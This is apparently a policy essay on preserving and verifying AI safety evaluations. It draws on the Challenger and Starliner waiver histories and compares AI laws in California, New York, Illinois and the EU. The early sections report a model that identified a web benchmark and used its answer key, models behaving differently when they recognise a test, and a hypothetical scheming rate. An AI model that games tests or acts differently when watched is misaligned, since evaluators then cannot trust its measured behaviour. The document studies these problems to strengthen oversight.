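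A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next. METR found that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a 200-task test splits the same way, and the model has a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed third, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs of the same checkpoint is about 2.9 percentage points (√(2 × 67 × 0.25) = 5.8 tasks). A difference of five points therefore means little. Averaging six attempts at each task cuts this variation by a factor of about 2.4. A developer whose checkpoint scored 22% on an old run and 18% on a new one can't claim that it meets a limit of 20%, and should report both scores.

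Tests that use the live internet are even harder to repeat, because pages disappear and new ones may discuss the test. Kirgis and colleagues mention hacking agents that found the answers to their challenges in online blogs, and web agents that went to the page that stored the benchmark's dataset. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, recount a more deliberate case from an Anthropic report. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and guessed from the peculiar style of the questions which benchmark it was. It then found the answer key and used it. An old model re-run on such a test might score higher just because the answers have become easier to find. The old transcript is more reliable, provided it includes the pages the model read.

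When test questions become public, an old checkpoint can still take the test fairly if the evaluator cuts off internet access, because its training ended before the questions were published. A newer model may have trained on them, which would spoil the comparison between the two. Evaluators can partly check for this by scoring public and private tasks separately. When METR excluded the public tasks, about 15% of the set, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR suspects that the model is just good at that kind of task. METR could calculate both figures from old results because it knew which task each result belonged to.

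Even with identical weights and questions, a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe Anthropic research that found internal signs that a model recognized a test on about 26% of the problems in one software benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. They also cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly more often. A re-run in a more artificial setting could therefore make a model look better behaved than the first test did.

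This matters most when a developer changes what its limit applies to. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, the limit is 10%, and a model schemes in 5% of tests but would scheme in 25% of cases in ordinary use. A developer that had promised "under 10% in tests" and now wants to promise "under 10% in use" has to build a more realistic test, because re-scoring the old transcripts or repeating the old test would not measure behavior in ordinary use. If it averaged results from artificial and realistic settings together, it may not be able to separate them later.

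### Who keeps the weights

An evaluation can be re-run in five years only if somebody still has the model checkpoint. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This is a substantial commitment, although storing the weights costs little.

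It may not cover every version used in a safety test. METR's chart, for instance, has an entry for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", and OpenAI lent METR a model version without safeguards. A developer might reasonably not count either as a released model. If the verdict depended on such a version, the released weights are only a substitute for it.

A developer can promise to keep a model's weights without agreeing to let anyone run them. Running an old model may also require hardware and software that the company has since replaced, and staff to get it working. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a normal evaluation of a current model, partly because its own equipment and tasks break during the work. ARC Prize's 62.7% result for Astra cost $26,000. A developer that wants its old verdicts to be testable should therefore keep the serving software with the weights. It should also occasionally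 load an old checkpoint and repeat a few tasks to see whether it still gives similar results.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so outsiders don't depend on the developer's promises. METR has measured several such models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and China's DeepSeek-V3. Outsiders still have to reproduce the test conditions. Epoch ran another DeepSeek model through an outside hosting company for data security and found that it did equally well there on public benchmarks. But the host's error rate was so high that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems from the easier FrontierMath tiers, which made the result less certain.

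### Who holds the only transcript

Anthropic has stated that external evaluations of its models use zero-data-retention settings, which means the company running the model does not store the questions it receives or the answers it returns. METR asks companies that host open models to do the same, because its tasks are private and might otherwise end up in a later model's training data.

The outside tester therefore holds the only transcript. If it loses or deletes its files, nobody can re-score the evaluation. If the developer later changes its threshold, it needs the tester's help to apply the new rule to the outside evidence. The arrangement does help accountability in one way, because the developer cannot quietly discard an embarrassing transcript that only the tester holds.

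The tester's copy may also be incomplete. Kirgis and colleagues note that a model's instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the agent software and partly from the model's provider, so it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the model received. A tester may never see the provider's instructions, or may get the model's reasoning only as a summary or in a form it can't read. The software behind Astra's 99.9% passes along reasoning in an unreadable form. If the provider keeps no records, any part of the transcript that the tester didn't receive is lost.

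OpenAI avoided the last problem with Sol by giving METR the unedited reasoning, but under a confidentiality agreement. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on non-public information, although they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for secrets. METR did not change any conclusions after the review. The organisation with the best record of a test may therefore not be free to share it.

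Developers and testers could fix most of this in the contract, without the developer keeping any test questions. The contract could specify how long the tester must keep the transcripts, who takes them over if the tester closes, and which of the provider's settings and reasoning the tester must receive. The tester could also give the developer a cryptographic hash of each transcript, a short code calculated from the file that reveals nothing useful about its contents. If the tester produced the transcript years later, the developer could recalculate the code to check whether anyone had altered the file since the day of the test.

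## Whether written waivers restrain the people who grant them

A complete file shows later readers what an organisation knew when it relaxed a limit, but writing the file may not have changed the decision. Supporters of written waivers expect people to refuse weak requests if they have to sign their names to written reasons. Sceptics expect people to decide first and find reasons afterwards, so the file mostly makes a risky decision look careful. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is a good test of these views because NASA had signed a waiver for the joint that failed, and investigators published much of the paperwork and questioned the people involved.

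### The joint and its waiver

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments (a field joint), and the second ring was meant to hold if the first failed.

A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in memos in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found no reply to either memo.

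In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R, which meant that it had a backup seal and that losing both seals could destroy the shuttle. Yet NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. After more tests, Marshall changed the classification to Criticality 1 on 17 December 1982, which meant that the failure of one seal could destroy the shuttle.

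The new label put the joint in conflict with a 1977 rule that most shuttle systems be fail-safe, meaning that they could fail once and the mission could still end successfully. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. Two other officials told the commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

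The hazard entry behind the waiver listed the worst outcome as loss of the mission, the vehicle and the crew. But several managers who relied on it thought the danger was smaller. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme and took part in the approval, testified that he had expected the second ring to work except when the parts of a joint fit together badly. Nobody wrote this qualification into the waiver, so no later reviewer could check it. These officials approved the document, but their signatures are not evidence that they believed the classification in it.

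Most of the later paperwork didn't use the new classification either. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as 1R on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

### How the limit moved

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, they worked out how much damage a ring could take, and revised the answer as the damage got worse.

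| When | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) of erosion on a first O-ring | Flights continued, and the next top-level review did not hear of it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | They accepted up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | Soot past the first ring in two field joints, on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
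| April 1985 | A first ring eroded by 0.171 inches that had probably never sealed, and damage to the second | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it flight by flight |

The margin in 1984 was thin, since 0.095 inches is only about 5.6% more than 0.090. A later test showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, which made the margin look comfortable. But both margins depended on a prediction of the worst possible erosion, which failed in April 1985. The damaged rings were in the joint that attaches the nozzle, where Thiokol had predicted at most 0.070 inches of erosion on the first ring, and the actual erosion was about 2.4 times that. The Rogers Commission calculated that a similar error in a field joint would mean 0.225 inches of erosion, far more than any ring had survived in the tests.

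Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, reasoned that the ring had probably been faulty from the start, because putty in the joint could hide a bad seal during the leak check, and that a check at higher pressure would catch the next one. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the ring. Field joints had one incident in the first nine flights. After NASA raised their test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the flights had one. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88% as the pressure went up. The check meant to verify the seals was probably damaging them, and Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer both told the commission that they had known of the connection.

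### The launch constraint

Under Marshall's written definition, a launch constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy, who imposed a constraint in July 1985 and then waived it for six flights in a row, read the definition more loosely. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest evidence at each flight readiness review and showing that the damage was still within past experience.

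Four of those six flights came back with erosion in a nozzle joint, and a fifth had signs of heat on a ring. If Mulloy had followed the written definition, each waiver would have needed a reason to believe that the damage would not recur, and he would have had trouble writing the second one. He instead read it in a way that let him count each damaged flight that returned safely as experience that justified the next.

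He also placed no constraint on the field joints, where the backup was more doubtful. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that because the analysis of one joint had been so wrong, he should have doubted the analysis of the other.

In December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear long-standing problems. Brian Russell of Thiokol supplied 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although he belonged to a team that was still trying to fix it. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 staff marked the problem closed in the tracking system anyway. The quality office therefore didn't raise it at the readiness reviews, and Challenger flew on 28 January with no seventh waiver on file.

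The constraint had never stopped a launch, but it had required Mulloy to consider the O-rings before each one. Nobody noticed when a clerical error removed that requirement.

### What was on file and who saw it

Marshall reported to the shuttle programme office in Houston, which reported to headquarters. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the programme office about any launch constraint, but it did not. The Rogers Commission found that neither Arnold Aldrich, who ran the programme office, nor Jesse Moore, who chaired the final readiness review at headquarters, knew of the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers.

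Part of the reason was a 1983 change that reduced what Marshall had to report. The programme's managers received none of Marshall's monthly lists of open problems in 1984 and 1985. Reports also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. An 18-page analysis from February 1985 warned that cold made leaks past the first ring more likely. For the headquarters review, it was reduced to a single chart that omitted temperature. The chart called the risk acceptable partly because of "redundancy", although Marshall had ruled more than two years earlier that the joint had no reliable backup.

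Headquarters did receive a full history of the erosion in August 1985, when Marshall and Thiokol briefed officials there and recommended that flights continue while engineers worked faster on a repair. The commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. Better circulation of the file might therefore not have stopped the launches.

The evidence about temperature was also on file, but nobody had assembled it. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it, and Stanley Reinartz of Marshall decided not to tell the programme office about the dispute. During the discussion, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage and saw no pattern. When the undamaged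 flights are included, field joints were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage would be C(20,3)/C(24,7), or about 1 in 300. This result is somewhat less striking than it looks, because the commission drew the line between cold and warm flights after seeing the data. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger was launched. A file that holds only failures or only passes can hide the cause of the failures.

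### Vaughan's account

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared NASA's reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight made managers think that the next was less risky. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes this picture in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the launch was a terrible mistake, not misconduct. Someone playing Russian roulette knows that the gun is loaded, but Vaughan found that engineering analysis and safe flights had convinced the people involved that flying was safe, as quoted on the safety consultancy Aerossurance's page *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

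Vaughan calls the process the normalisation of deviance. A sign of danger appeared, managers formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had accepted before instead of with the original expectation of no damage. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that engineers would work out what had gone wrong and fix it so it would not happen again. So they did more than sign forms, and their repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

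If she is right, the paperwork may have made matters worse, because each signed acceptance gave the next reviewer an official precedent. The same drift could happen with an AI safety test. If a developer accepts any model whose risk score is at most 10% higher than that of the last accepted model, the accepted score could more than double after eight releases (1.1⁸ is about 2.14), even though no single increase looks alarming. A reviewer who sees only the latest request and the one before it will not notice. To prevent this, every request would have to show the original limit and the total change since then.

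Marshall broke a rule when it failed to report the launch constraint, which is a serious objection to Vaughan's account. She found that no rules were broken and that the launch came from conformity to NASA's norms, according to a summary in Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Not everyone had come to see the erosion as normal, either. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his management in writing that a failure in a field joint could cost lives. That October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!". *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the commission's harsher conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

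Vaughan's defenders can answer part of this. NASA's reporting rules were scattered over many documents, and the commission found little agreement about which applied when. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions because tests showed that the second ring would seal in the first fraction of a second. But the rule on launch constraints was specific, and confusion about other rules doesn't explain why Marshall ignored it. Vaughan's account explains very well how the acceptable amount of erosion grew, but less well why news of the constraint never left Marshall. A comparison with the original limit would not have solved that problem, because someone outside Marshall had to receive the file and have the power to refuse.

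### An authority that owns the waivers

NASA had few independent safety staff in 1986. The Rogers Commission found that safety offices at Marshall and at the launch site reported to the managers whose work they were checking. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

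On 1 February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, with its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem, much as it had once treated O-ring erosion.

In recommendation R7.5-1, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed an independent technical authority responsible for technical requirements and "all waivers to them". Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted it to decide what counted as an anomaly. This matters for Vaughan's problem because a project that decides for itself which events are anomalies can accept a new kind of damage without requesting a waiver.

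NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, written for an earlier edition of its space flight rules, explains that the agency put the idea into practice by creating three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, across all space flight programmes. NASA's administrator formally delegates their power to them. The engineering department, not the programme, signs an engineering authority's performance appraisal. If a technical authority refuses a programme's request to be released from an agency requirement, the programme must accept the refusal, appeal to a higher level or withdraw the request.

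But NASA did not give these officials authority over every waiver. A programme also sets its own requirements, called derived requirements, and its board can waive them as long as the programme still meets every higher-level requirement. In NASA's example, the agency requires a pressure tank to have a minimum safety factor, and a project adds extra margin. The project may later decide to drop that margin itself, but it needs the technical authority's approval to go below the agency's minimum.

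This division seems sensible, since otherwise the technical authority would have to approve every design change. It is less reassuring when applied to Challenger. The fail-safe rule came from the top of the shuttle programme, so an independent authority might well have had to approve the 1983 waiver. But the erosion limits came from Marshall and Thiokol, and would probably have counted as derived requirements. Once the waiver was in place, Marshall could perhaps have kept raising those limits without outside approval.

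Technical authorities sit on a programme's boards and can file a formal dissent, which goes to the next level and, if necessary, to the administrator. The programme may generally proceed "at risk" while the dissent is pending, although it must inform the next level. That may be harmless if the disputed action is a purchase order, but an appeal cannot undo a launch.

### Accepted anomalies on Starliner

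NASA had used technical authorities for well over a decade when it launched two astronauts on Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the International Space Station, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA later brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule after more than nine months in orbit.

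The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the 312-page investigation report that NASA released in February 2026. Thrusters failed on the crewed flight, as they had on both earlier, uncrewed test flights. Before the first of those flights, in 2019, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", in the report's words. Accepting it this way misrepresented how serious the risk was. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that investigators of the earlier flights had often stopped short of the direct cause or accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly". Aerospace America quotes him as adding that they had sometimes diagnosed the wrong cause.

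This case looks much like the O-rings, since both involved a known departure from the design limits, flights that came back safely and a formal acceptance. The pressure came from a different source, NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews, which the investigators listed among the root causes because it led the programme to accept more risk. Some staff also felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Even if separate funding frees a technical authority from a programme's budget, the authority may still share the agency's hopes for the programme.

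Separate funding and a formal right to dissent evidently did not stop NASA from accepting a fault in Starliner that its engineers could not explain. This doesn't prove that the Columbia board's remedy failed. Nobody can count the bad waivers that programmes withdrew expecting a refusal, and NASA eventually decided not to put the crew back in the capsule.

NASA did not classify the flight as a mishap or close call while it was under way. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA, argued that this left people confused about who should decide how the crew came home. NASA applied its most serious classification, "Type A", only in February 2026. The investigators wanted this classification partly so that the episode would enter the agency's mishap database, where people working on later programmes could find it.

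### Who can overrule the safety body at an AI developer

AI developers have no equivalent of R7.5-1, so each decides who may change a threshold or accept a result beyond it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) with the help of seven outside experts. It recommends that OpenAI "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group", a group of OpenAI staff that reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do.

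The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework supports the institute's premise. The advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decisions and accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group's participation. The group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and its advice on them follows the same process, so the person who can accept a model beyond a threshold can also approve a different threshold. A committee of OpenAI's board may review these decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework after the Hugging Face break-in may change this arrangement.

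This is closer to Mulloy's position in 1985 than to a NASA waiver today, with the important difference that the board is supposed to be watching. Under NASA's scheme, the manager who accepts the risk cannot also approve the waiver. But the institute is asking for more than NASA has, because NASA's administrator can also overrule the safety side by settling a dispute against a technical authority. The main protection is that the dispute must first go through several levels, with a record at each.

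An absolute veto would also be worth little if the chief executive could replace the people who held it. Their pay, appraisals and length of appointment may matter as much as their formal power, as NASA recognised when it stopped funding technical authorities from programme budgets. A company might reasonably object that a veto lets a few employees block a release for bad reasons. To address this, it could allow the board, but not the executive who has promised a launch date, to overrule them in writing.

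At other companies the lines of authority are less clear or less demanding. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of executive leadership. It found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. A company without such a procedure never needs a waiver, so it never creates a record of granting one. Anthropic's October 2024 policy was more explicit about changes to it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed them, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

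The institute's grades warrant some caution, because one of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's response. But its finding about who makes the final decision at OpenAI does not depend on the grades, since anyone can check it against the published framework.

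OpenAI's April 2025 framework also commits the company to documenting the reports its advisory group receives and the group's reasoning, and it lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. The company promised to publish its reasons for major releases but did not specifically promise to disclose when leadership rejected the group's advice. An employee who asked for the summary might therefore learn of a disagreement that customers and regulators would not. Mulloy's waivers were similarly on file at Marshall, where the people who could have stopped the launch had no reason to look for them.

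## What the law requires AI developers to keep and show

In California, a large AI developer can now be fined for breaking its own published safety framework. But the developer writes the framework and chooses its thresholds, so the law restrains changes mainly through the duties they trigger. A developer might have to publish a change with reasons, keep the test evidence, let someone inspect that evidence, or reassess its earlier models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed binding rules for large AI developers. These rules are much stricter about publishing a change than about keeping the evidence behind it.

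### California's 30-day rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage.

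A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act does not define the phrase. If the framework sets a limit of 20%, a developer could hardly call raising it to 35% immaterial. But if the framework states the threshold only in words, and the matching test score appears in an internal test plan, the developer could raise the score without changing the framework, and the 30-day rule might never apply.

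The rule also lets a developer release a model first and explain the new threshold up to 30 days after changing it. But at release, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators took part.

California's only retention rule covers redacted text. A developer may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must keep the redacted text for five years. It does not have to keep material that was never in the document, which will usually include the transcripts, the marking rules and the checkpoint. A US nuclear licensee, by contrast, must keep a record of who carried out each inspection and what they found.

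The state sees very little of the test evidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office. The Act exempts both kinds of document from public records requests. It gives no official the power to inspect test files, although the attorney general could ask a court for them in a lawsuit against a developer. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it.

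Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. An employee who saw a manager raise a limit to fit a result could use that channel, but only if she believed in good faith that the change was dangerous or illegal, not just bad practice.

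SB 53 does not require a developer to reassess earlier models after it changes a threshold. The developer must publish a new report for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and its own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial. Changing a threshold does not modify the model. Because the framework applies to all of a developer's frontier models, tightening a threshold might leave an older model out of compliance, but relaxing one would not.

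### The rule New York repealed

New York briefly had a stronger rule. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, the 2025 bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, required developers to record the specific tests and results used to assess a model, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers had to keep this record for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. They also had to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, for the same period. The requirement to record tests in enough detail for replication was still in the statute as signed, according to the site.

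Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole 2025 article and replaces it with a text close to SB 53, including the same 30-day rule for material modifications and the same five-year rule for redactions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the earlier safety protocol had to detail the developer's testing procedures, while the framework that replaced it has to cover thresholds, safeguards and outside evaluations.

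The repealed duty would have helped people rerun an evaluation more than re-score one. An outsider can replicate a procedure without the transcripts, so a developer could arguably have deleted them and still complied. The duty also did not clearly cover the checkpoint. But it would have required developers to keep test results for a period tied to the model's use. If a model stayed in use for three years, its developer would have had to keep the test records for eight.

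The final Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter than California's in a few respects. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds, which makes it harder to omit the working figures. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, versus 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

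Even without a new statute, New York could recover part of what it lost. The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may consider extra reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. If the office required developers to report each model's score against both the old and new thresholds, they would have to keep at least the scores. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

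### Illinois and the new auditors

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance. The prominent exception is that, from 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a first and reports that the maximum penalties are the same as New York's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, a year after the Act's rules on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers.

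The audit gives someone outside the company a reason to ask for test evidence. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists access, reporting, retention and publication requirements for the audit results. These should preserve the auditor's conclusions, but anyone who later wants to re-score the test transcripts would need the transcripts themselves.

A compliance audit is also narrow, because it checks only whether a developer followed its framework. If the framework lets the chief executive raise a threshold after seeing a result, the auditor may have to report that the chief executive complied. The auditor can confirm that the decision was properly documented without knowing whether the new threshold is safe.

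California has started to regulate AI auditors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed laws. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety and risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before SB 813 passed, calls these organisations "super-auditors" because they could judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum.

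As the governor's office describes them, these two laws create a supply of auditors but don't require developers to hire them. They may still affect record-keeping. If the state's standards specify what evidence an auditor must see before signing, a developer that wants the auditor's signature will have to keep that evidence.

### The European Union

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, explains the European rules. The EU AI Act's safety requirements bind any company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office exempts it. That is a tenth of the computing in California's definition. A Code of Practice sets out how a developer can comply, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the most serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, but Meta has not, so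 it must demonstrate compliance another way.

A developer can therefore decline to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models over time, and for access to test the models. Kodama and Chen say enforcement starts in August 2026.

The Code is the most demanding of these rules on records. A signatory that updates its framework must add a changelog, with a version number and date, explaining how and why the framework changed. It must also give the AI Office access to the update. The public may see only a summary. The signatory must keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and supply it if the AI Office asks. It must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

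A detailed description goes well beyond what SB 53 requires, but it is still the developer's own account of the test, and the AI Office could not use it to check how the test was marked.

Outside evaluators who keep their own transcripts can fill some of this gap. The Code requires a signatory to use outside evaluators for a new model unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The signatory should give them adequate access and resources, which may include earlier results and a version of the model with minimal safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days.

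The Code also comes closest to requiring developers to re-check earlier models. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Discovering a broken test could well meet that condition, but deciding to tolerate a higher score probably would not, since it makes the old case easier to support.

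### The rules compared

| Rule | Must the developer publish a changed threshold with reasons? | Must it keep test evidence? | Who may inspect the evidence? | Must it assess earlier models again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Yes, within 30 days, if it materially changes the framework | Only text redacted from published documents, for five years | The Act names nobody; the state receives summaries and incident reports | No |
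| New York RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | The Act names nobody; a state office receives summaries and may require more reporting | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | It must publish and annually update its framework, on terms close to California's | The Act has retention rules for audit results | An independent auditor, every year | The annual audit covers compliance, not new tests of old models |
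| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice (enforcement from August 2026) | It must explain changes to the AI Office; the public may get a summary | A detailed description of evaluations and results, for ten years | The AI Office, on request | Only if something materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks |

### A raised threshold and deleted transcripts

Suppose the developer in the earlier worked example, whose model scored 29% against its framework's limit of 20%, raises the limit to 35% on 1 March 2028, when all four sets of rules apply. It releases the model on 10 March as "below threshold", publishes the new framework with its reasons on 30 March, and deletes the transcripts the next day.

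The deletion by itself would probably break none of these rules. California and New York require the developer to keep only redacted text, so it would have to keep a transcript passage only if it had quoted the passage in a published report and then blacked it out. Under the European Code, the developer need only keep a detailed description of the evaluation and its results. LaRoche criticizes the same gap in how the state laws treat incidents.

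Illinois is a less certain case. An auditor arriving in June would find the scores and dates but no transcripts, and might have to report that she could not confirm the 29%. The developer could argue that it had given her access to everything it held. She could reply that a right of access means little if a company may delete its records first. Her argument would be much stronger if the developer deleted the files because it knew she was coming.

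The developer is more likely to have broken the law before the deletion. Its old framework was in force until 1 March. If that framework required safeguards as soon as a model passed 20%, and staff used the model internally for two weeks without them, the developer failed to comply with its framework. California, for example, can fine it for that, and raising the limit afterwards does not undo the violation. The same applies if the framework required board approval for changes and nobody asked the board.

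The announcement of 10 March is also risky. For the next 20 days, anyone who read the published framework would see a limit of 20% and conclude that the model had scored less than that. California and New York forbid a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The developer could point out in its defence that its release report gave the 29%. This defence would be weaker if the report had given only a verdict.

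A prosecutor could prove either violation with only the score and the dated versions of the framework. She would need the transcripts to show that the scorer had missed correct answers and that the true score was 40%. Deleting the transcripts therefore protects the developer against an accusation of misscoring, the only one of these accusations that cannot be proved or disproved from its published documents.

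The deletion itself could be unlawful in two cases. If the developer promised in its framework to keep transcripts, California and New York can enforce that promise. General rules on preserving evidence may also apply if the developer already expected a lawsuit or an investigation. A developer that promises to keep its records therefore takes on a legal risk that a less careful competitor avoids by promising nothing.

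### Proposals and voluntary promises

No act of Congress imposes comparable duties. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might violate SB 53, which also forbids false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

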